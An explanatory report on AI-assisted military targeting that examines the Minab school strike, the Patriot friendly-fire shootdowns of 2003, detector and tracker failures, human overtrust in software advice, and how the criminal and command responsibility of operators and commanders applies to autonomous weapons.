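Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, which Outlook India published in September 2026. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the statement is consistent with what is publicly known, and the former officials in O'Connor's article also say that the AI systems largely worked as programmed. The software's design raises a harder question for Palantir, because a system that combines hundreds of intelligence sources could show the officer how old the information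 on each target is, and refuse to rank a target whose latest photograph is seven years old until someone has checked it again. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries don't get such features in AI tools because they rarely ask for them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). If his description is right, Claude did not order the attack. It could still have written a summary of the compound that left out the school, or it may have had nothing to do with Minab. His admission also shows that a company whose model is part of a targeting system may be unable to find out what the model contributed to a strike.

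The strike could quite possibly have happened without Maven. In 1991 US forces bombed a shelter in Iraq by mistake and killed more than 400 civilians. In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Neither disaster involved anything like Maven. But without software that speeds up planning, CENTCOM might not have attempted 1,000 targets on the first day, and it might have waited for a new photograph before striking a minor naval compound in Minab.

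### Missiles, drones and the next strike

The weapons used at Minab were missiles, not drones, and they were not autonomous, because people had selected their target. The case still matters for drones because the mistake came before anyone chose a weapon. A planner could have sent a Tomahawk, a piloted aircraft or a Hornet drone to the location the database supplied.

The choice of weapon affects the chance that someone will notice the mistake. A pilot watching live video might see children in a yard and turn away. Nobody could intervene in this way with a drone like those investigators described in Zaporizhzhia, which carry stored coordinates and have no link to an operator. If the drone's software looked for "a large building" at the stored location, it would correctly recognize the school as one and attack it.

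A faster campaign also leaves less time to learn from a mistake before the next strikes. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. According to CNN's sources, analysts completed the first two stages of damage assessment within a week. At the campaign's average pace, US forces struck about 2,400 targets in a week. If one percent of those targets had records as wrong as the school's, US forces would have made 24 more strikes on the wrong place before those two stages were complete. The one percent is hypothetical, but the Los Angeles Times reported that some US target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

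The lesson may not have reached the people who needed it. CNN's sources said CENTCOM "locked down" what investigators had learned from service members and let only a few officers see it, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it. Lewis thinks the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the result afterwards, rather than in whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

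### The inquiry

The Pentagon opened a formal inquiry within weeks under Army Regulation 15-6, which covers fact-finding investigations ordered by a commander. Lawfare reports that the inquiry is led by a general outside the chain of command of those involved. An unnamed official told NPR that it would determine "not if this happened, but how this mistake happened". The Pentagon therefore seems to have settled the question of responsibility internally by March, three months before Trump said "I don't think it was us".

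CNN reported that the general's findings reached CENTCOM in April. On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July the Pentagon still described it as ongoing. An official told CNN that the mistakes went back years and involved several layers, so they needed further examination. The database's history supports this explanation but does not explain why even a partial report was withheld.

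CNN also reported that, as of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the next standard stage of damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all available intelligence on a strike. One source said this review could not run alongside the independent inquiry. Others called the lack of a review unprecedented for such a prominent strike. Another source suggested a political motive: in 2025 a DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the agency's director lost his job. No document has confirmed that motive.

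In March six Democratic senators demanded an explanation of the strike, and more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth with questions about the use of AI. On 13 July more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified version of the findings within a week and for a plan to prevent a repeat. In September Representative Thomas Massie filed a resolution to impeach Hegseth. It notes that the strike came after Hegseth had moved to repeal the military's civilian-protection requirements.

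Outside bodies did not wait for the Pentagon before reaching their own conclusions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), published after the preliminary US findings leaked in March, rejected the idea that the strike was "a blameless mistake". In September the UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. According to Crust News, the mission considered the school "clearly identifiable" and wrote that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not find the report credible.

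In May Cooper promised to make the findings public once the investigation was done. On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the midterm elections on 3 November, although the report had been nearly finished for months. On 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

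## How automated systems identify the wrong target

The Minab strike went wrong because of an out-of-date record. An automated attack can also fail because a camera doesn't capture an object clearly, a recognition model misidentifies it, a drone miscalculates its own position, a tracker switches from one object to another, or a person accepts the software's wrong answer. These errors need different remedies. A sharper camera, for example, would not have corrected the Minab database.

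### What the camera does not capture

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detection programs that search drone photographs for missing people. On clear daylight photographs, the programs found about 75 to 89 percent of the people. The researchers then altered the photographs to imitate smoke, dust and low light. The programs found 15 to 41 percent of the people in heavy smoke, 5 to 16 percent in heavy dust, and none at the light level of a dim dusk.

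One of the programs found 2 of 759 people in 300 real photographs taken at dusk or night. It had trained on staged rescue scenes, while these photographs showed city streets, which probably explains part of the failure. Simulated rain made little difference on one set of photographs but prevented almost every detection on the other, probably because the streaks there were much larger relative to the people. A figure for performance in rain therefore means little without the size of the picture and of the people in it.

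This was a civilian rescue test. In an attack, soldiers are safer if the software misses them, but when it is used to check for civilians near a target, missing them makes a busy road look empty. Vinaykumar and Kamasani call this kind of failure silent, because a picture without detections looks the same whether the ground is empty or the program has failed. Bad conditions can also produce false detections. Strong glare raised one program's false alarms from 33 to 655.

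Distance also makes targets harder to recognise. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. That is half the range reported for ZIR's module.

### Camouflage and unfamiliar places

A clear picture doesn't help if the object looks unlike anything in the training data. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector at the Dutch research organisation TNO on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both whether the detector names objects correctly and how accurately it marks their positions, so the score is not the percentage of vehicles identified.

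The detector scored 86.6 on photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. Branches and nets lowered the score most because they break up a vehicle's outline. Using an image generator to add artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss. The photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground in which the vehicles were easy to see, so detection from a drone at altitude would be harder.

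Thermal cameras work in the dark, but software that reads their images has the same difficulty with unfamiliar settings. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues trained a vehicle detector on three collections of thermal drone images. It scored 63.3 on new images from those collections, 50.8 on a similar collection it had not trained on, and 25.6 on one that drones filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up. Adding real thermal images from the two unfamiliar collections to the training data raised the last two scores to 67.5 and 52.3. An army that has just moved into new territory may not have such images yet.

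Neither TNO test measures how often a detector mistakes a civilian vehicle, such as a furniture van, for an army truck, which is the error that matters most for civilians. Every type in the camouflage test was military, and the thermal detector had only one category, "vehicle". The scores do show that recognition gets worse in new conditions.

The tests did not include decoys either. Better shape recognition offers little protection against a good decoy, because it is built in the shape of a tank. Most decoys only waste the attacker's weapon, but one beside a farmhouse can draw a strike onto the people inside.

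### The right object in the wrong place

Software can recognise an object correctly and still attack the wrong target if its information about the place is wrong, for example because the data is out of date or the navigation is faulty. Suppose an officer allows a drone to attack trucks only inside the fence of an ammunition depot. If the drone's estimate of its position is off by 500 metres, it may correctly recognise trucks in a supermarket's delivery yard and attack them.

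An enemy can cause such an error on purpose by sending counterfeit satellite signals. This is known as spoofing, and it makes a drone miscalculate its position and fly off course, as Kyiv Post explains. Some Ukrainian drones avoid the problem by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). This method is less reliable when snow, floods or shelling have changed the ground since the images were taken.

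A drone can also know its destination and fail to reach it, like the one in Zaporizhzhia that hit a wall.

### When the tracker changes targets

The earlier example of a truck that disappears behind a bus resembles real cases. The Institute for the Study of War reports that footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 lock on to an armoured vehicle, then turn away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The footage doesn't show why the drone switched targets.

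Researchers can reproduce such switches with ordinary video. *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025) describes a clip in which a widely used tracking model follows a zebra until something partly hides it, then switches to a different zebra. A modified version that keeps a separate memory of similar-looking objects stays on the right animal. *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions* (2026), a comparison of tracking programs on drone video, found that the programs confused one object with another mainly after an object had been hidden for a long time or after the viewing angle had changed sharply, as it does whenever an attack drone dives.

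Some guidance software is designed to adjust the mark a pilot places on a target. In November 2025, Pavlov and Hunder, reporting for Reuters, quoted a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex, whose system has a trained "memory bank" of cars, motorcycles and other objects. If Mex sets a mark while the drone is still two or three kilometres from a car, the system "will already adjust to it". This corrects an imprecise mark, and if the car is alone on the track, the pilot has still chosen the target. If two cars are close together, the software may determine which one the drone follows.

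### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good recognition model can be wrong about most of the objects it flags when real targets are rare. Suppose a model examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military. It correctly flags 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,900, or 198. Only 95 of its 293 flags, or 32 percent, are right. Its maker could truthfully advertise 98 percent accuracy, because the model classified 9,797 of the 10,000 objects correctly.

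| Military objects among 10,000 | Civilian objects wrongly flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 95 | 20 | 83% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2 percent raises the share of correct flags to about 83 percent. Using the original program on a front line where half of all objects are military raises that share to 98 percent. A drone's success at the front is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform on a road through towns far behind the line.

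If every flag triggers an attack, the program with the 2 percent error rate hits two civilian objects for each military one. The improved program still hits 20 civilian objects and 95 military ones. A person who rejected nine out of ten wrong flags, and none of the right ones, would spare as many civilian objects as a tenfold cut in the software's error rate. But that person would need information the software didn't have, because someone looking at the same blurred picture may well make the same mistake.

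### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented case of these errors in combat involves the US Army's Patriot, an air-defence system from the 1980s that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by how they fly and launches interceptor missiles at threats. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains that in one mode an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft in less than two weeks.

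#### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew fired an interceptor, which killed both men on board the Tornado. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names them as Kevin Main and David Williams.

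The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the inquiry summary in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Cove, an Australian Army site, reports that three minutes passed between classification and destruction. Both figures can be right because the longer period includes the interceptor's flight.

The crew could check little in that minute. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture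 of the air traffic.

The mistake was likely because the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, although the known Iraqi threat would have justified much narrower ones. The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had held fire, but the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system.

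#### The F/A-18

Commanders responded by putting the Patriot launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready, but they left the batteries in automatic mode. On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the non-existent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot, Nathan White, died.

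US Central Command's summary differs from Hawley's account. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the summary said that the battery and the headquarters both mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, which would be an ordinary misclassification. In Hawley's version, a false radar signal started the engagement, the interceptor switched to a different object, and the officer did not know or did not remember what the order would do. Hawley's account is more detailed and draws on a long study of the incidents, but the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defense secretary, warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

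An Army inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had followed their training.

#### What the review found

The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the electronic identification system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence units shared too little information. It also judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not skies full of friendly aircraft. It called for more operator control, with new software, displays and training.

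Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out that the base-rate problem explains much of what happened. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriots, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down about one friendly flight in 20,000. That error rate is tiny, but there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so 18 percent of the engagements were mistakes.

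Earlier tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but operators' training did not include this information. In 1992 Hawley had also written a paper on the dangers of such automation. After 2003 the Army taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests when operators met situations they had not trained for. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet that it had mistaken for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems*. Both pilots ejected safely.

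### Accepting wrong advice

People defer to software even when nobody has trained them to. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to tell enemy combatants from civilians in hard-to-judge images, with advice from a robot. The two experiments had 135 and 423 participants, the Houston Herald reports. The researchers told participants that the robot had limited abilities and could be wrong, and its advice was in fact random. About two-thirds of them still let it change their minds when it disagreed with them, according to UC Merced's summary, *Study* (2024). In the first experiment, it made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen.

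The participants deferred without any evidence that the advice was reliable, which is worrying for any safeguard that relies on a person's approval. However, the killing was simulated, and soldiers with legal duties might be more careful. Real targeting software also does much better than chance, so deferring to it is often sensible.

In the example with 293 flags, suppose a reviewer doubts all 198 wrong ones but defers to the software on two-thirds of them. The reviewer then approves 132 civilian objects along with the 95 military ones, so only 42 percent of the approved targets are right, compared with 32 percent without a reviewer.

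### People also misidentify targets

Software errors are a reason to prefer people only if people make fewer errors. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. The platoon's snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. With every source in agreement, Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

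Ramos thinks software that could compare the reports and point out contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting it make the decision. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he argues that computers lack the judgment of intent and context needed to tell these apart. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open sky or at sea, where there is less to confuse them.

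The example of the child is persuasive, since matching someone to a stored profile doesn't reveal why they are crouching. But Ramos's own case shows that experienced soldiers with several sources can also misjudge, and the Patriot shootdowns happened in the sort of setting he considers easier for machines. His story also can't show how often people make such mistakes, because that would require knowing how many similar decisions soldiers got right.

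Human analysts recognised objects more accurately than Maven's software in old Pentagon data, one of the few published comparisons of the two.

To compare how well people and software identify targets, researchers would have to give both the same recordings and the same time to decide, using scenes in which investigators had established what every object was. The proportion of civilians would have to match the place where the army plans to fight, because error rates on a test range full of tanks are a poor guide to error rates in a market town. Researchers would need results for people alone, for software alone and for people reviewing the software's proposals, with darkness, smoke and camouflage reported separately.

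Comparing the error rates of pilots and targeting programs would require counting the attacks each declined to make as well as those it made. Armies record strikes far more carefully than decisions not to strike. At best, strike records can show what share of strikes hit the wrong object. They can't show how many civilian objects the pilot or program examined and correctly left alone.

Finally, the comparison would have to measure how widely errors repeat. If a tired pilot mistakes an ambulance for an army truck, the next pilot may not make the same mistake. But a recognition model that confuses the two can repeat the error on every drone that carries it until someone notices, although one update could then correct them all.

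## Criminal and disciplinary responsibility of operators and commanders

A strike on the wrong target can have several causes, but a criminal court judges each defendant individually on what that person knew and intended. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, found that no one had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or with AI-enabled targeting software. Trials over how an army chose its targets are rare even for conventional attacks. Any account of how courts would handle these strikes is therefore a forecast based on statutes and on older cases in which people made the decisions.

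### From the operator to the ministry

If a drone crew attacks a furniture van that it has mistaken for an ammunition truck, the operator has a duty to call off the attack on learning that the van is civilian, provided the drone can still receive the command. Article 33 of the Rome Statute (International Criminal Court [ICC], 2021), the court's founding treaty, excuses an operator who followed a superior's order only if the operator had a legal duty to obey and did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. This defence would normally cover an order to hit a truck that intelligence officers had identified as an ammunition carrier, but not an order to hit a marked ambulance full of patients.

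An officer who approves a target proposed by software becomes responsible for verifying it, even if the approval takes only seconds. A commander who orders the attack shares that responsibility and must also prevent and punish crimes by subordinates.

Before operators and commanders can use a weapon, other officials must put it into service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, obliges member states to check whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, points out that this review examines the weapon itself and not its use in particular circumstances. An official who clears a drone for attacks on tanks in open desert has not approved a colonel's decision to send it into a town. According to Bo, it is unsettled whether reviewers or programmers could be criminally liable for their part in a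 later war crime.

Breaching one of these duties is not automatically a crime. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute makes it a crime to neglect precautions. An ICC prosecutor still has to prove one of the crimes in the statute.

### What a prosecutor must prove

Three war crimes in Article 8 of the Rome Statute matter most here. Two are intentionally directing an attack against civilians and intentionally directing one against civilian objects. The third is launching an attack knowing it will cause civilian harm that is "clearly excessive" compared with the expected military advantage. The word "clearly" makes this crime harder to prove than a breach of the ordinary proportionality rule. The statute includes the third crime only for wars between states.

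Article 30 sets intent and knowledge as the general mental element. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge includes awareness that a circumstance exists, for example that a van belongs to a furniture company.

A pilot who destroys a van full of furniture commits a war crime if he knows what it carries, but not if he is sure that it carries shells, because he then does not know the fact that makes the attack criminal. Article 32 of the Rome Statute excuses a mistake of fact that negates the required mental element, even if the mistake was unreasonable. The ICC therefore cannot convict a pilot for an honest mistake of this kind just because he was careless. Carelessness still matters as evidence, because judges may not believe a pilot who claims to have mistaken a clearly marked ambulance for a tank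 in daylight.

Autonomy makes two further gaps in this law more important, one of which concerns failures to act. In Bo's 2022 example, a weapon programmed to attack tanks instead attacks a bus full of civilians, and its operator does not stop it. Most national criminal laws treat such an omission like an act if the person had a duty to intervene. The Rome Statute's drafters deleted a general clause to that effect, and scholars disagree about the legal effect of the deletion. The operator must also have been able to intervene, which is doubtful for someone who can transmit to a group of drones only once a minute.

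The other gap concerns indiscriminate attacks, in which the attacker fails to direct the weapon at a specific military target but is not aiming at civilians. Humanitarian law prohibits these attacks, but the Rome Statute does not make them a separate crime. International judges have instead treated some of them as attacks on civilians, most recently in the ICC's case against the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda. Bo considers this an awkward fit, since someone who risks civilians' lives has a different state of mind from someone who sets out to kill them.

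### The dispute over recklessness

A pilot who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the van carries furniture, and attacks anyway, falls between the pilot who knows it does and the pilot who is honestly mistaken. Lawyers call this recklessness. Continental lawyers use the related term *dolus eventualis* for foreseeing a possible harm and accepting it.

The ICC would probably not convict a pilot who recklessly accepted a one-in-three chance of causing harm. In the case against Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, the court refused to extend liability to people who merely foresaw and accepted a risk, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025). They must be aware that harm *will* occur, which means near certainty.

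Other sources of law are less lenient. Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully", which many lawyers read as including recklessness. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) finds that several international courts have accepted recklessness as criminal intent, though not consistently, and that a growing number of scholars agree with those courts. After a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, Human Rights Watch told the US defense secretary that people who commit serious violations "intentionally or recklessly" are responsible for war crimes (Cox, 2019, *Recklessness and War Crimes*).

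In a later article, *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021), Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, doubts that court rulings can settle the matter and calls the judgments of international tribunals a subsidiary source of customary law, the unwritten law formed by what states do and accept as binding. This is a serious objection to the claim that recklessness is already enough everywhere, particularly for the United States, which has not ratified Additional Protocol I. States can still punish recklessness under their own law. US military law, for example, already covers involuntary manslaughter and dereliction of duty, neither of which requires intent to kill civilians.

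Even if recklessness were enough for a conviction, many strikes would still go unpunished. The Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises an earlier article by Bo, who concluded that even this lower standard would not be met in most cases where people and machines work together. Recklessness requires the accused to have noticed the risk. People who defer to software, as most participants did in the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, may not notice it, and an operator who sincerely trusts the software is at most negligent.

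### Command responsibility, element by element

A commander who orders a war crime is liable for giving the order. Command responsibility covers commanders who gave no such order but let the crime happen. For military commanders, Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires a prosecutor to prove that:

1. the accused had effective command or authority, and control, over the forces involved;
2. those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction;
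3. the crime resulted from the accused's failure to control them properly;
4. the accused knew, or should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to commit it;
5. the accused failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to report it for investigation and prosecution.

Effective control means the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes. The trial judges in the ICC case against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician later acquitted on appeal on other grounds, listed signs of such control, including the power to issue orders, discipline troops and withdraw them from fighting. Some scholars argue that a commander has similar control over an autonomous weapon, because the commander can restrict it to an area or call it back. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that commanders make such decisions about every weapon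 in their arsenal. They cannot promote a drone, teach it right from wrong or threaten it with prison. Spadaro's reading of Article 28 is better, because the article was written for relations between people.

A larger obstacle to a commander's liability under Article 28 is that, as Spadaro explains, a subordinate must have committed a crime in all its elements, including the mental one. A drone has no mind, and an operator who honestly trusted it has committed no crime either. A commander may therefore fall outside Article 28 even if they were far more careless than the operator.

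In the Minab strike, for example, senior commanders ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence, according to CNN's sources. If everyone below them honestly believed that the school was a naval building, no subordinate committed a war crime for which the commanders could answer under Article 28. A prosecutor would then have to prove that the commanders themselves had the intent and knowledge required for a war crime.

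The "should have known" test allows a commander to be convicted for something close to negligence, but only once it is proved that a subordinate committed the crime with full criminal intent. It is also uncertain how much a commander should have known about a machine. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had a stricter rule, and its appeals judges held in the case of the Croatian commander Tihomir Blaškić that knowing of some risk, however low, was not enough. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, accept that the Rome Statute's wording is broader, but add that a system acting at machine speed may produce no warning before the harm occurs.

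Civilian superiors, such as defence ministers, have more protection than military commanders. They are liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, and only if the crimes concerned activities under their responsibility and control.

A drone's autonomy does not change command responsibility when a subordinate has a criminal purpose. If an operator sets a drone to attack any person and deliberately sends it into a crowded market, a commander who knew of the plan and let it go ahead is liable under Article 28.

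### Schmitt's answer and the flights nobody observes

Schmitt argues that autonomous weapons leave no gap in criminal responsibility, because a person decides how to program the weapon and where to use it. Whoever programs it to commit war crimes is responsible for doing so. An operator who sends a weapon that can't tell civilians from combatants into an area where the two are mixed commits the crime of indiscriminate attack, and so does a commander who orders it. Superiors who knew and did nothing are also liable.

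Schmitt's argument is persuasive for the cases it uses, in which somebody knew that the weapon was unsuitable, but less so for a weapon that passed its tests and then failed unexpectedly. Crootof (2016) observes in *War Torts* that such a weapon might sink a cruise ship without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, in which case no one would be criminally liable. Schmitt's example also relies on a crime of indiscriminate attack, which the Rome Statute doesn't list separately, so an ICC prosecutor would have to charge it as an attack on civilians.

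Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that once jamming cuts a drone's link behind enemy lines, nobody can check what it saw or attacked, even afterwards. The only remaining evidence is the instructions given before launch, which describe a category of target rather than the vehicle or building the drone hit. Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that a commander is unlikely to face prosecution if the system kills unforeseeably during an unobserved flight.

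That is probably right as a prediction, but it applies more to the flight than to the launch. Before the launch, the commander chose the area, the category of target, the time limit and a drone that could not be recalled. Orders, maps and test reports can document those choices even if the drone burns up. Commanders in Ukraine can also foresee jamming, since it is the reason armies there adopted onboard targeting. An officer who launches knowing that the link will probably fail has chosen an unsupervised attack, and if the officer still has not sent a second drone to look at the results after ten such flights, the failure to find out what the weapon does is also deliberate.

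The objection is stronger where a prosecutor needs to prove what the commander expected. If nobody checks what the first ten flights hit, the prosecutor cannot show that the commander knew the drones were hitting civilian trucks. Armies therefore have good reason to make inspection compulsory, since without it there may be no evidence to distinguish a knowing crime from an honest mistake.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz uses the July strike in Zaporizhzhia as an example and asks who intended the three deaths, given that the operators had selected a category of target rather than a victim. A prosecutor might not need to prove that anyone intended them. According to the investigators, people sent the drone to a filling station. If the station was a civilian object and the people who sent the drone knew it, directing the attack there was already a war crime, whatever target the software selected on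 arrival. If they honestly believed that the station supplied the army, the case would depend on how much civilian harm they expected. Either way, the decisive evidence concerns why the planner chose the station, and Ukrainian investigators can't learn that from a circuit board.

The designers of a swarm determine what its commander can later claim to have decided. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) compares two designs. In one, the swarm attacks only after each drone's own threshold is met, and explicit human confirmations are recorded, so an investigator can trace them. In the other, one lead drone directs the rest, and an investigator must establish whether the person who set the leader's limits understood what the followers would do. The article recommends tamper-proof records of what the sensors detected and the software's confidence level, but warns that if an enemy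 feeds the drones false information, the records can appear to be in order even though the decision was wrong.

The Lieber Institute article *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* argues that responsibility must be based on a judgment the commander actually makes. The decision to launch is such a judgment if the commander knows enough about the area and the weapon. If the commander knows neither, the signature on the order identifies someone to blame but doesn't show that anyone exercised judgment.

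### Kunduz, Kabul and the World Central Kitchen convoy

Armies have often killed civilians by mistake when people selected every target. Three well-known cases show how rarely this leads to a trial.

On 3 October 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz run by Médecins Sans Frontières and killed 42 patients and staff. The crew had been looking for a building several hundred metres away that Taliban fighters had seized. They had taken off in a hurry without the list of protected sites, and their targeting equipment pointed them to an empty field, so they picked the nearest large building that seemed to match the description. After an investigation, the US military disciplined 16 service members, with penalties ranging from counselling and retraining to letters of reprimand and removal from command.

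According to Just Security, the military accepted that some of the 16 had violated the laws of war but brought no criminal charges because the violations were unintentional. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called that decision "inexplicable" and pointed to earlier prosecutions for reckless acts, according to Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016). The article argues in response that the killings were reckless or negligent but not purposeful. The outcome of the Kunduz case therefore depended heavily on the dispute over recklessness, which no court ever ruled on.

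On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, including seven children. Analysts had followed a white car for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing a bomb for the Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US charity, and the suspicious containers in the car probably held water. An inquiry by the Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of law. That December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendation that nobody be punished.

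On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones fired at three cars of the aid group World Central Kitchen in Gaza, one after another, and killed seven aid workers. The group had coordinated its route with the Israeli military, but the details had not reached the people directing the strike, who believed that Hamas gunmen were in the cars. Within days, the military's own inquiry described a grave misidentification and found that the attack had violated standing orders. The military dismissed two officers, a colonel and a major, and reprimanded three senior commanders. Mark Binskin, a retired air chief marshal whom Australia sent to review the case, concluded that the attackers had not knowingly targeted aid workers. When Binskin's report appeared that August, Israeli military lawyers were still considering whether to open a criminal case.

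Punishment in these cases corresponded to whether investigators found a broken rule, not to the number of deaths. They found that someone had broken a specific rule in the Kunduz strike, which led to sanctions for 16 people, and in the World Central Kitchen strike in Gaza, which led to sanctions for five. In Kabul, they decided that people had broadly followed the rules but reached the wrong conclusion, and no one was sanctioned. Three cases are too few to prove a pattern, but this one is plausible because an army can discipline a soldier much more easily for violating an order than for a bad judgment that the orders allowed.

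If that pattern holds, automation could lead to fewer officers being disciplined, even if no law changes. An officer who approves a software proposal in the prescribed 20 seconds has followed procedure, even if the procedure is far too lax. Armies can prevent this by writing stricter procedures, such as requiring a photograph from the past week. An officer who approved a strike without one would then have violated an order and could lose a command without anyone having to prove intent.

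Drawing on the US military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties, Hathaway and Khan found that investigators relied on inadequate video and incomplete strike logs, and that units investigated themselves. The unit that ordered a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, which killed dozens of women and children, also carried out the casualty assessment. Hathaway and Khan write that everyone involved in a targeting process can feel blameless, since the analyst can point to the commander and the commander to the intelligence. They doubt that more prosecutions alone would correct faulty systems, and put more weight on states' duty to correct them.

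### A colonel, sixty drones and a town

Suppose a colonel learns that the enemy is moving shells through a town in one make of commercial truck. The colonel sends sixty drones with orders to attack any truck of that make within the town limits. Jamming will cut their links, so nobody can call them back. The drones identify the make correctly, but they burn a bakery's truck along with the others.

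Whether the colonel committed a crime depends first on what the colonel believed. If intelligence officers reported that the residents and their vehicles had left, and the colonel believed them, the colonel made an honest mistake and the ICC would have no basis to convict. If the colonel knew that the bakery used such trucks and wanted them destroyed as well, the colonel directed an attack against civilian objects.

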